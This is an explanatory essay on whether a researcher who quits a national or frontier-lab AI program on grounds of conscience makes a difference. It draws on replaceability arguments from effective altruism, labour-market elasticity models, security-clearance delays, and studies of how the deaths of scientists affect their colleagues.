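# Replaceability and the counterfactual impact of leaving a national AI program

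## What does it mean to say that leaving is pointless?

Replaceability is the degree to which a job's results would be the same if the next most likely person held it. The idea comes up when people choose work for its effect on the world. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have argued about it since the early 2010s, mostly with doctors, bankers and charity workers in mind. People also use it to argue against leaving a job one has doubts about. A researcher who thinks a government's AI program is dangerous and is considering quitting will often hear that it is pointless because someone less scrupulous will take the job.

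Staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, reason in a similar way. Joe Benton left the safety team at Anthropic, one of these labs, in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who want to do right by the world but feel trapped in a race where less conscientious people take their place if they stop, and they risk taking part in enormous harm if they carry on.

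### The claim and its two premises

The strongest case for staying is roughly that the program will replace you. Many people could do your work, and the program has money and the backing of a government whose reasons for wanting it don't depend on your approval. The people willing to take a job you left on grounds of conscience will almost always be less troubled by those grounds than you were. So the program continues as before, but without someone who might have delayed a reckless experiment or reported a bad result.

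The claim that leaving is pointless assumes that someone else will fill the post and that this person will be less scrupulous. Both premises appear in a 1973 thought experiment by Bernard Williams, which the philosopher William MacAskill retells in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). George, who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, someone else will do the job with far greater zeal, and production will go further than it would have under George.

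The usual wording combines two premises that support different conclusions. If only the first is true, and the successor behaves just as the leaver did, then leaving changes nothing at the program and can fairly be called pointless. If the second is also true, leaving makes things worse. Anyone who believes both premises should therefore say that leaving is harmful and that staying does some good, which is a much stronger claim and needs more evidence. MacAskill comes close to making this claim about a similar case, an altruistic engineer at a petrochemical company. Because she cares about emissions and the typical petroleum engineer does not, she might cause less carbon dioxide to be released than her replacement would. By the same reasoning, her resignation would raise emissions. But MacAskill presents this only as a possibility, and the argument depends on many other people wanting the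 job.

The premises also trade off against each other. Suppose that a researcher's work adds 10 units of harm a year and that a less careful successor would add 12.5 (the numbers are invented). If someone is certain to fill the post, leaving adds 2.5 units. If the chance is 60 percent, leaving lowers the expected harm from 10 to 7.5. The break-even point is 80 percent. In general, leaving lowers the expected harm at the program whenever *p* × *k* is less than *h*, where *p* is the chance that the post is filled, *k* is the harm a successor would do and *h* is the harm the researcher does. So a researcher can accept that any successor would be less careful and still have reason to leave, provided that the post is hard enough to fill.

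Whole companies and countries use the argument too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed it in October 2026 in an open letter to researchers at the labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he rejects the arguments that the United States must get to self-improving AI before China does, and that each American company must get there first because only it would deploy the technology morally. His reason is that neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely. This is compatible with the second premise, since one developer may well be more scrupulous than another, but Bengio disputes whether the difference is large enough to matter when even the careful developer cannot control the result.

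### Direct and counterfactual impact

All of this depends on a distinction between two ways of measuring what a person does. Direct impact is what someone visibly does in a job, ignoring what would have happened otherwise. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the person takes an action and what would happen if they did not.

The standard example is a surgeon, and Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Replaceability* (2012) gives figures for it. A surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, has a direct impact of about 4,000 lives saved. Suppose she retires at 47. Her colleagues work longer hours for a while, the hospital hires another surgeon, and together they save the roughly 2,000 people she would still have operated on. On these assumptions, her early retirement causes no extra deaths, even though it halves her direct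 impact.

Kaufman then lets the surgeons differ in skill. If a surgeon would have saved 4,400 people over a full career and her replacement 4,000, her counterfactual impact is 400 lives. If she would have saved only 3,600, it is minus 400, and patients would have done better had she chosen another profession, even though she saved thousands of lives directly. Direct and counterfactual impact can therefore differ in sign as well as in size. This also applies to harmful work. A researcher may visibly advance a dangerous program and still leave it less dangerous than it would have been, because she is slower or more careful than her replacement would have been.

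It is easy to read too much into the surgeon example. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, did a lot to popularise it and later published a correction. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) points out that the example shows only that true impact is less than direct impact, not how much less. If someone's direct impact is very harmful, their true impact could be half as large and still do a lot of harm. The employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. The top candidate is also, on average, better at the job than the runner-up, so a harmful project may well slow down when its best people leave.

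The same post includes an apology. In its early days, 80,000 Hours admits, it sometimes suggested that direct impact is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. (Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, says in a comment under another blog post that the organisation never argued this, so the two accounts do not quite match.)

### Three ways of counting

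80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* credits MacAskill with naming three answers to how far the comparison should reach: the simple view, simplistic replaceability and correct replaceability. It explains only the last, but the surrounding debate makes the other two clear enough.

On the simple view, one counts direct impact and stops. A researcher who leaves takes all of their output away from the program.

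Under simplistic replaceability, a person's impact is what they accomplish minus what their successor would have accomplished. The surgeon example uses this calculation, and so does MacAskill's 2013 paper, in which a charity worker who saves ten lives a week, and whose replacement would have saved nine, makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex. The claim that leaving is pointless nearly always rests on this kind of comparison between two people in the same job.

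Correct replaceability covers everything that would have gone differently, including in other jobs. Filling one post opens another, which must be filled in turn. *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice* (Todd, 2012) calls this the Iteration Effect. Imagine that a researcher leaves a national program, which hires an engineer from a robotics firm. The firm replaces the engineer with a new graduate who would otherwise have joined a university group working on AI safety, and the university finds nobody. The program has lost nothing, but the safety group is one person short. The researcher never thought about that group and would have liked to protect it.

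The chain of replacements could as easily have ended somewhere harmless, or pulled somebody out of a worse job. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about taking jobs. If someone about as suitable would have filled the position anyway, the newcomer may mostly be advancing the priorities of the people displaced, because they are now free to do something else. Leaving has the reverse effect. Each person who moves up the chain stops doing whatever they cared about before, and how bad that is depends on what they were doing.

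Almost nobody can trace such a chain in practice. Ben Kuhn's post *Replaceability arguments are overblown* argues that employers' hiring decisions are so opaque that a reliable estimate is nearly impossible, and that in most practical cases the replaceability argument either fails or cannot be assessed. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that many uses of the argument make the analysis worse, but he does not see why ignorance should favour the assumption that one more person in a field adds one more person's worth of work. He defaults to the ordinary economic answer, which is that an extra person adds a fraction of a job, depending on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay. Christiano seems right, because not knowing who would take over is a poor reason to assume either that nobody would or that the replacement would be a perfect substitute.

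### What counts as a national AI program

A national AI program is an effort run or contracted by a state to build or deploy advanced AI for national advantage. The United States runs one such program itself, the Genesis Mission. The executive order that created it in November 2025 compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directed the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science from the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal data. The US Department of Defense also contracts work out to private labs. In the summer of 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop AI for national security. A researcher at one of these companies who works on such a contract is part of a national program, while a colleague who trains a commercial chatbot is not, though the same model may end up serving both purposes.

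Public money alone does not make a project a national AI program. According to Bengio, the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026 to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. The money funds advanced AI, but the stated purpose is to keep AI under human control rather than to get ahead of another country, so LawZero falls outside the definition or is at most a borderline case.

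Most of the recent testimony about staying and leaving comes from private labs, and it only partly applies to state programs. Some differences between the two strengthen the claim that leaving is pointless, while others weaken it.

Security clearances and citizenship rules shrink the pool of possible successors, which should make a state position harder to fill. Governments also tend to fix pay and headcount in advance. The economics post from 80,000 Hours says that when places are capped and qualified candidates outnumber them, as with medical training in Britain, one more applicant doesn't change how many people end up in the profession. By the same logic, neither does one fewer. But if a government pays far less than the labs, there may be no spare candidates, and then the fixed pay leaves the position empty. Which case applies will vary by program, and probably by position.

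Benton could publish his reasons under his own name within two weeks of leaving, but someone who leaves classified work may be breaking the law by explaining what went wrong. Evidence about what the public learns from lab resignations therefore probably overstates what it would learn from a resignation inside a state program. The evidence applies better to contracted work at a private lab.

### Five parts of the effect of leaving

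The net effect of leaving is the sum of five parts. Each can be positive or negative, and positive means the world is better off because the person left. The signs below are the ones that someone worried about the program would assign.

| Part | Better for the departure if | Worse for the departure if |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost | a dangerous system arrives later | safety research stops |
| Change in how the job is done | the successor is slower or more careful | the successor cuts corners |
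| Change among the colleagues who stay | they start to voice doubts | they lose an ally who spoke up |
| What outsiders learn | they hear of a risk they can act on | they draw a false conclusion |
| What the leaver does next | they do useful work elsewhere | they speed up a rival program |

Work lost is whatever the program no longer gets done, plus any gaps further down the chain as replacements leave their own jobs. Whether the loss is good or bad depends heavily on the kind of work. Capabilities work makes AI more powerful, and safety work is meant to make it less dangerous. Some research does both, and people may then disagree even about whether losing it is good or bad.

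The claim that leaving is pointless concerns only the first two parts. Its first premise is that no work is lost, and its second is that the job is done in a more harmful way. For the invented researcher at the break-even point, the 20 percent chance of an empty post prevents an average of 2 units of harm a year, and the 80 percent chance of a successor who does 2.5 units more harm adds an average of 2. These effects cancel out, so whether to leave depends entirely on the other three parts, which the premises don't cover.

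The researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 illustrates those three parts. Coxon warned publicly about the race between AI companies, as others had when they left AI labs. Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that this time key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Comparing Coxon with whoever took over the job would miss this endorsement. It would also miss the effect on Benton, who had already left and meant to explain himself at some point, but wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more straight away.

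Benton's next job was at METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, where he hoped to show that outside checks on AI companies are possible. The impact of his leaving also includes whatever he achieves there, minus what METR's next-best candidate would have achieved in the same job.

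## How many researchers does a program lose when one leaves?

In the standard economic model, a program loses between zero and one researcher when one leaves. Employers compete slightly harder for the remaining researchers, which raises pay. The higher pay leads some employers to cut jobs and draws in some people from other fields. The size of the loss depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of labour demand, *e_d*, is the percentage by which employers cut the number of jobs when pay rises by one percent. The elasticity of labour supply, *e_s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to take those jobs grows with the same rise in pay.

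### Deriving the fraction

Imagine a market with 10,000 researchers of roughly equal skill and so many employers that none of them can set pay alone. One researcher quits the field. At the old rate of pay, employers still want 10,000 people but only 9,999 are willing, so pay rises by a small percentage, *x*. In a market of *L* people, employers respond by cutting *L* × *e_d* × *x*/100 jobs, and *L* × *e_s* × *x*/100 outsiders step in. Pay stops rising once the cuts and the newcomers together make up for the one missing person:

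*L* × (*e_d* + *e_s*) × *x*/100 = 1

Dividing the jobs cut by this total gives the expected loss:

Jobs lost = *e_d* / (*e_d* + *e_s*)

The size of the market cancels out. If *e_d* is 2 and *e_s* is 0.5, pay rises by 0.004 percent, or $8 a year on a salary of $200,000. Employers cut 0.8 of a job and outsiders fill the other 0.2. If *e_d* is 0.5 and *e_s* is 2, pay rises by the same $8, but only 0.2 of a job disappears, because outsiders respond more strongly to pay than employers.

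The invented researcher in the break-even example breaks even if the program's expected loss is 0.2 of a job. If the loss were 0.8 of a job, leaving would cut the expected harm at the program from 10 units a year to 2.5.

No employer cuts eight tenths of a job or revises its plans over eight dollars. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, who worked through the economics for 80,000 Hours in 2014, accepts that most individual decisions change nothing visible. But if a thousand departures would change hiring and one usually doesn't, some departure along the way must cause an employer to act. Suppose employers review their plans after every hundred departures and then cut 80 jobs. Only one departure in each hundred triggers the cut, so a researcher who has no idea where they fall in the count should expect their departure to eliminate 0.8 of a job.

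Someone inside a small program may well know how much their own departure would matter, though. If two people on a team of six have already left, and the manager has said that a third departure would end the project, the market-wide average is the wrong estimate of what the program would lose.

### Jobs in the market and jobs at the program

The formula counts jobs across a whole market, and a program is usually only part of that market. A researcher who moves from a government contract to a commercial chatbot is still in the market for AI researchers. Even if the researcher gives up AI, the job that disappears may be at another employer that was less willing to pay.

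In O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's extreme case, a single firm in a perfectly competitive market can hire as many people as it likes at the going rate, so the supply of labour to that firm is infinitely elastic. With an infinite *e_s*, the formula gives a loss of zero. For a program, the relevant elasticity is therefore how many more people would come to work there if it paid one percent more.

Economists have occasionally measured the elasticity of labor supply to a single employer. Among the studies O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cites, one puts it at 1.4 for teachers at a Norwegian school. Of two studies of nurses at individual hospitals, one finds between 1.3 and 3.8 and the other finds 0.1. If the employer's elasticity of demand were 1, the nursing estimates would imply a loss of 0.21 to 0.91 of a job for each nurse who leaves. There seem to be no such estimates for AI researchers in government, so any figure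 for them depends on a guess about what kind of market they are in.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan makes guesses of this sort for several kinds of work. The guesses are about how many jobs are created when one person joins, but for such small changes the same fraction applies when one person leaves.

| Type of work | Jobs gained or lost | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with capped entry, such as barristers in Britain | close to 0 | qualified candidates outnumber places |
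| Banking and consultancy | less than 0.5 | workers switch easily between industries |
| Charity work | perhaps 0.5 to 1 | people want this work in particular and respond little to pay |
| Highly specialised jobs | close to 1 | employers cannot find enough suitable people |

In a comment on Ben Kuhn's post, Todd gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. Both sets of figures come from reasoning with the model rather than from data on particular industries.

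### Where the formula breaks

The formula fails in one direction for the capped professions at the top of the table, since the next person in the queue takes the place without any change in pay. But the effect depends on the stage at which someone leaves. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan points out that a qualified British doctor who quits does reduce the number of doctors, because the medical schools don't train a replacement. The analysis puts that loss at around half a doctor. A researcher who already has a security clearance is probably more like the qualified doctor than like an applicant to medical school.

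The formula fails in the other direction under threshold hiring, where an employer takes everyone who meets a high standard and leaves posts empty when nobody does. Kuhn's example in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* is the trading firm Jane Street, which he describes as expanding as fast as it can find people able to do the work. Taking a job there doesn't deprive anyone else of one, so by the same logic a departure leaves the firm one person short. Kuhn admits that a perfectly rational firm might spend more on recruiting until this stopped being true. But he doubts that firms, especially profitable ones, are that rational, and he thinks higher pay might not attract many more people.

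Christiano replies that a firm's hiring threshold depends on whether one more person would make it money, which in turn depends on how crowded the whole industry is. As people leave the industry, the threshold slowly falls, and the firm hires candidates it would have rejected before. From inside the firm this looks like threshold hiring, but over time the result is close to ordinary supply and demand.

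Both can be right over different periods. If a program takes two years to lower its hiring standard, it is short a researcher for that time, which could be most of the time that matters in a race to build a system. Christiano's argument is also weaker where the standard is partly legal, because a program that can settle for a less accomplished researcher still can't relax a citizenship rule just because applicants are scarce.

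A single dominant employer may have to raise everybody's pay if it makes one recruit a better offer, so an extra person costs it more than their own salary. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects this to make one person's effect slightly larger than under competition, but that depends on the shape of the supply curve. If supply is a straight line, the effect is smaller. For example, when supply and demand are equally steep, the program loses a third of a job instead of half when one person leaves. If the employer can quietly offer one valuable recruit more without raising the others' pay, the result is closer to the competitive one.

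### Pay, citizenship and clearance

A state program probably differs from all these markets in several ways, most visibly in pay. In July 2026 the US Department of Defense was recruiting software engineers to support its AI strategy at salaries starting from $125,776, for terms of at most two years (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*). Anthropic's staff cost it about $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). The comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure is the cost to the company, not a salary, but a year of the government's starting pay equals about five weeks of what Anthropic spends on an employee.

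With a gap that wide, people who could work at a frontier lab but choose the government must want something other than money. The department's chief technology officer appealed to such motives when he called the recruitment drive "a call to action for patriotic forward-deployed engineers". People like this probably respond little to small changes in pay, which makes them more like the charity workers in the table than the bankers. That raises the expected loss, as does the pay scale, which limits what a manager can do to attract outsiders when somebody leaves.

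They apply much less to private labs doing government work, which can pay what they like. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a count cited in an article on AI pay, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026). The figures suggest that a rich company can replace large numbers of researchers, at least by headcount, but they don't show how many it would have employed if fewer had left.

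Citizenship rules also raise the loss, because they keep people out no matter how much the program pays. Under *Executive Order 12968* (1995), in the Federal Register, only US citizens are normally eligible for access to classified information, whether they are contractors or government staff. Foreigners with special expertise can get limited access for a specific project if investigators can check the previous ten years of their lives, but they can see only what the government would be willing to release to their own country.

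The number of AI researchers this rule excludes is uncertain. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. If only those with American first degrees were citizens, the rule would remove more than two thirds of the pool. The true share is probably smaller, since many people become citizens later. Of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in the sample who were in the United States in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions six years later, long enough for some to have naturalised.

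Eligible candidates then have to wait. ClearanceJobs, a site for people who work with classified information, reports that contractors in 2026 wait an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. If a post stood empty for 243 days before someone filled it, the program would lose a third of one researcher's work over two years, even though it had replaced the person who left.

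The wait is often shorter in practice. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, roughly 80 percent of people going through federal vetting can start work before the final decision. By late 2028, the government aims to make preliminary decisions for most high-risk posts within 45 days, which would reduce the two-year loss to about 6 percent. But the 80 percent figure is based on incomplete returns and includes jobs with no access to secrets. A recruit to a classified AI project may be on the payroll for months before seeing the leaver's part of the work. The 1995 order allows temporary access during an investigation only in exceptional circumstances and for particular categories of information.

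A vetting queue can also cause a shortage, even when there are plenty of candidates. Tech Force, a federal scheme that brings engineers into government for two years, had hired roughly 200 people by May 2026 but put only 10 to work. By November about 500 were working, against a goal of 1,000 for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The chief information officer of the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission, complained that getting recruits started took too long. If the government can process only a limited number of people each month, a leaver's replacement takes a place another recruit would have had, and the government is one person short until the queue clears.

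AI specialists may be scarce as well as slow to arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, some officials described difficulty getting access to technical experts who could assess contractors' AI proposals. These officials were buying AI rather than building it, so their experience is only indirect evidence about research posts.

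### Hiring caps and compulsion

Rules on headcount can raise or lower the loss. A February 2025 presidential order (Federal Register, 2025) told agencies to plan for no more than one hire for every four departures. At that ratio, the expected loss is at least 0.75 of a job per departure. According to NAFSA, an association for international education, agency heads could exempt positions they considered necessary for national security, so the limit might not have applied to a national AI program.

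*Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (GAO, 2026) reports that nearly 378,000 people left the 22 agencies it covers during 2025 and about 127,000 joined, or roughly one for every three who left. The government was shrinking these agencies on purpose, so this ratio doesn't show how likely a researcher who resigns from an AI program is to leave a permanent gap. If managers have to lose ten people and one resigns, they may dismiss only nine others, in which case the agency ends up with as many staff as it would have had without the resignation. In a program that the government is trying to expand, an unfilled post is more likely to be a real loss.

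A government that can compel people to work would push the loss towards zero, and might stop the researcher from leaving at all. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other business, but it excludes contracts of employment. A lab could therefore have to deliver a system while its researchers remained free to resign. It would have good reason to replace them at almost any price, which would make its demand for labour inelastic and lower the expected loss. Conscription, or fewer legal limits on what the state can order people to do, could lower it further.

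Most of these conditions suggest that when a specialist with a clearance leaves a growing government program, the program loses a lot in the first months, perhaps close to a whole researcher. The loss probably shrinks over a year or two as the program recruits and vets new people. A private lab with a government contract should be able to replace people sooner because it pays well, except on work that requires a clearance.

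### The successor leaves a job too

The field can lose a researcher even when the program fills the vacant post within a week. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each time an AI job falls vacant, there is a 10 percent chance that the employer drops it, a 10 percent chance that someone from outside the field takes it, and an 80 percent chance that someone leaves another AI job to take it, which makes that job vacant. One departure then leads to a chain of five vacancies on average. The program loses an average of only 0.1 jobs, but the chain has a 50 percent chance of ending with a dropped job somewhere, so the field loses an average of 0.5.

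This is the elasticity formula in another form. The dropped posts correspond to *e_d* and the outsiders to *e_s*, while moves between employers only determine which employers lose researchers. A researcher who wants less AI research of any kind should care about the total loss of 0.5, while one who objects to a particular program should care mostly about that program's loss of 0.1 and about which employers lose the other 0.4.

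Christiano handles these knock-on effects by comparing the economy before and after a researcher stops working, rather than following the chain. He assumes that the economy was using its workers about as efficiently as it could both times. Under that assumption, the work lost is whatever was only just worth paying someone with those skills to do. That work could be anywhere, and it needn't resemble what the researcher was doing.

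He then drops the assumption that workers care only about money. Someone who refuses a job on moral grounds slightly reduces the workforce's overall willingness to do the objectionable work, which makes that work a little scarcer and more expensive. If a researcher's doubts are common in the field, their refusal and many others together raise the pay a program has to offer. The effect of any one refusal still depends on the people who are almost indifferent between the program and another job, since slightly better pay would bring them in.

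The assumption of efficiency is hard to accept for government work, where pay scales and clearance rules limit who can take which job. These rules also affect where the chain of vacancies leads. The quickest replacement for a researcher with a clearance is somebody who already has one, since the Department of Defense takes only about two days to accept an existing clearance for a move within the department. The program recovers almost at once, but the replacement leaves a vacancy in another national security job.

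The replacement may leave a job that the researcher would have wanted to protect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and infrastructure, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If an AI weapons project hired one of CISA's engineers to fill its vacancy, CISA would have to find a replacement from that queue.

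## How hard are specialised researchers to replace?

Filling a vacancy doesn't restore everything a program lost. The new person has to learn the work, may be worse at it, and has no history with the leaver's longtime colleagues. This loss is hard to measure because people don't resign at random. If a project slows down after its best engineer quits, the engineer may have quit because the project was already in trouble.

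Economists avoid this problem by studying losses that nobody chose or expected, mostly sudden deaths. They compare the employers or colleagues of people who died with similar employers or colleagues of people who didn't, after checking that both groups had followed the same trend before the deaths. Any gap that appears afterwards is probably due to the death.

### What a lost worker costs the employer

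Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, studied the effects of a worker's death at about 34,000 German firms with fewer than 30 employees. They excluded workers who had been in hospital or on long-term sick leave in the five years before they died, since their employers might have expected the death. In the year after the death, the remaining workers earned about 0.6 percent more and became more likely to stay. This suggests that the firms could not immediately hire equally good substitutes, because if they could, the death would not have changed how much they were willing to pay the others. Over five years, the extra pay at each firm came to about €4,241, or 13 percent of the dead worker's annual earnings. Most of it went to people in the same occupation as the worker who died.

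Jäger and colleagues use these raises to estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65 and 278 percent of a year's salary. The low figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra pay was for longer hours. Surveys of hiring and training costs usually give about one month's pay, but they leave out what the firm spends to keep its other workers and what it loses when an experienced person leaves.

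The average worker in the sample earned around €27,000 a year, so the figures don't transfer directly to AI researchers, but the pattern is more useful. Replacement cost more where few people outside the firm did the same kind of work, which is usually true of a specialist with a security clearance. It also cost more when the employer had to hire faster, so ten people who leave in the same month cost more to replace than ten who leave over several years, which gives researchers more leverage if they threaten to quit together.

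A researcher can be expensive to replace without much work being lost. A rich lab can spend two years' salary finding a successor and end up with roughly what it had before. A government program with a fixed pay scale can't easily give raises to the people who cover for the leaver, so its work is more likely to be delayed.

### What colleagues lose

Part of a researcher's value lies in making their collaborators more productive. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) matched American tax records to patents between 1996 and 2012 to study the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died early. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors' earnings were 4 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and their patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 percent lower. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members became more valuable to one another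 the longer they worked together, and was not explained by disruption at the firm or the loss of a more senior mentor. Even an able replacement would have to build that shared value from scratch.

German data are more reassuring for employers. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied 845 inventors who died unexpectedly at 60 or younger, and everyone who had shared a patent with them in the previous ten years. These collaborators produced moderately less after the death, but those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor showed no decline. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave.

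Poege and colleagues think the employer needed to keep its projects going, so it turned to the people who already knew the work and gave them better conditions or more resources. The promotions had tailed off before any effect on patents appeared, so they can't have been rewards for inventing more.

This is probably the best evidence that an organisation can absorb a departure, but it covers only the colleagues' patents and doesn't count the loss of those the dead inventor would have filed.

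### When the person is a star

The losses are larger for eminent scientists, or at least affect more people. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started from 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States and found 248 who had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. They excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The remaining 112 had an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of American medical schools. After the scientist's death, these coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover.

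That sounds small, but it applies to 47 people. If they were all equally productive, their combined loss would equal the entire output of between 2.4 and 3.8 of them. Someone who asked only whether the dead scientist's post had been filled would miss all of this. (A single employer would feel only part of it, because many of the coauthors worked elsewhere.)

The coauthors who lost most were those working on topics most similar to the star's, which suggests that they had relied on the star for ideas. The data don't fit the explanation that they suffered from losing a well-connected patron, because coauthors of stars with strong links to the main federal funder of medical research did no worse than others. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) finds much the same with a different measure. After the death of an eminent life scientist, high-quality work declined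 significantly only among collaborators who were intellectually close to the scientist. When a researcher leaves an AI program, the damage beyond the loss of their own work is probably greatest among the few people working on the same narrow problem.

The nearest historical case to a state losing many specialists at once is Germany in the 1930s, when the Nazi government dismissed mostly Jewish scientists from the universities. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compares these dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings a few years later. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. Waldinger also found that dismissing star scientists did far more harm than the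 average dismissal.

So people mattered about four times as much as buildings and were much harder to restore. But physicists of the period could do a lot with a blackboard and modest equipment, while AI researchers can do very little without a large supply of chips.

### When newcomers do better

A scientist's death can benefit the field even when it hurts collaborators. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) followed the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. As in the other studies, collaborators published much less in those subfields after the death. But the number of papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 percent on average, and an unusually large share of these papers became highly cited. Many of the people who wrote them were new to the subfield. In the version published in 2019, Azoulay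 and his colleagues explain that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive.

A researcher who resigns to slow a program down may end up helping it. Suppose the head of a capabilities team has spent years defending one approach and then resigns over the risks. The team may become worse at that approach, but it may also be free to try a better one.

How likely a researcher's departure is to bring renewal depends on who can enter the field. Anyone can submit a paper to a journal, but in a classified program managers decide who works on what, and they may well appoint the departing researcher's deputy. There is therefore less reason to expect renewal there than in an open academic field, though it could happen in a private lab where rival teams compete for the same chips.

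### A resignation is not a death

Evidence from deaths may overstate or understate the loss from a resignation. People who resign can hand over their notes, finish an experiment and answer questions months later, so on these grounds a program should lose less from a resignation than from a death. Poege and colleagues are unsure how far moves between employers should count as a loss of this kind, because inventors still share a good deal of knowledge with former colleagues at other companies. This advantage is smaller for classified projects, because staff can't normally discuss them with someone who no longer has access.

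Deaths also occur regardless of how committed researchers are to their work. But someone who resigns on grounds of conscience may have been working slowly, or avoiding the most dangerous projects, for a year beforehand. In that case, some of the loss has already happened by the time they leave.

Unlike a scientist who dies, one who leaves can also build a competitor. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, left after disagreements about the company's direction and founded Anthropic with other former staff in 2021. Whatever harm this did to OpenAI, it created another frontier lab. Leavers can also return, as Barret Zoph did in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI in 2024 and helping to found Thinking Machines Lab. A program is worse off when a researcher joins a rival than when one dies. If the concern is the whole race, joining a rival may cancel out everything the departure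 achieved.

### What the labs pay for

AI companies behave as though their best researchers were very hard to replace. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. Such large offers are hard to explain if the next-best candidate would do nearly as well. But they aren't conclusive, because a company may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor, or misjudge what one person can do.

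The evidence from senior departures is just as ambiguous. OpenAI lost Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in May 2024 and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, that September. It announced a new reasoning model, o3, in December 2024 and released GPT-5 in August 2025. The departures clearly didn't stop the company. They could still have delayed it by several months, but nobody can know how quickly OpenAI would have progressed if both had stayed.

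A better argument for paying so much is that research taste multiplies what a team can do with its computing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They measure the experimental part in computing time, so a researcher who gets as far as an expert with half the computing has twice the expert's taste.

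If the leader of a team that uses $300 million of computing a year resigns, and the successor needs 10 percent more computing to get the same results, the change costs $30 million a year. It could therefore be worth paying the original leader an enormous salary to stay.

A program also cannot fully make up for worse judgement by adding chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer series of experiments lets a researcher learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. A program in a race may be able to buy more chips but not have time for the extra rounds.

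### Computing power as the tighter limit

The usual reply is that labs have more good ideas than chips to test them on. When a researcher leaves, colleagues use that person's share of the computing power for experiments that had been waiting. On this view, the program loses only the difference in value between the departed researcher's experiments and the next best ones.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model that gives a rough size for this. Researchers find better algorithms by combining labour with computing for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

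Pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing)

Suppose 10 of a program's 100 equally good researchers leave and nobody replaces them. Labour falls by 10 percent. If the rate at which the program finds better algorithms is proportional to the square root of its labour, that rate falls by only about 5 percent, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.95.

The effect on the resulting AI systems is smaller still, because systems also improve when a lab trains them with more computing power. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast if training compute kept growing at its current rate. This implies algorithms account for between half and two thirds of progress. Losing a tenth of the researchers would then slow the program by around 3 percent.

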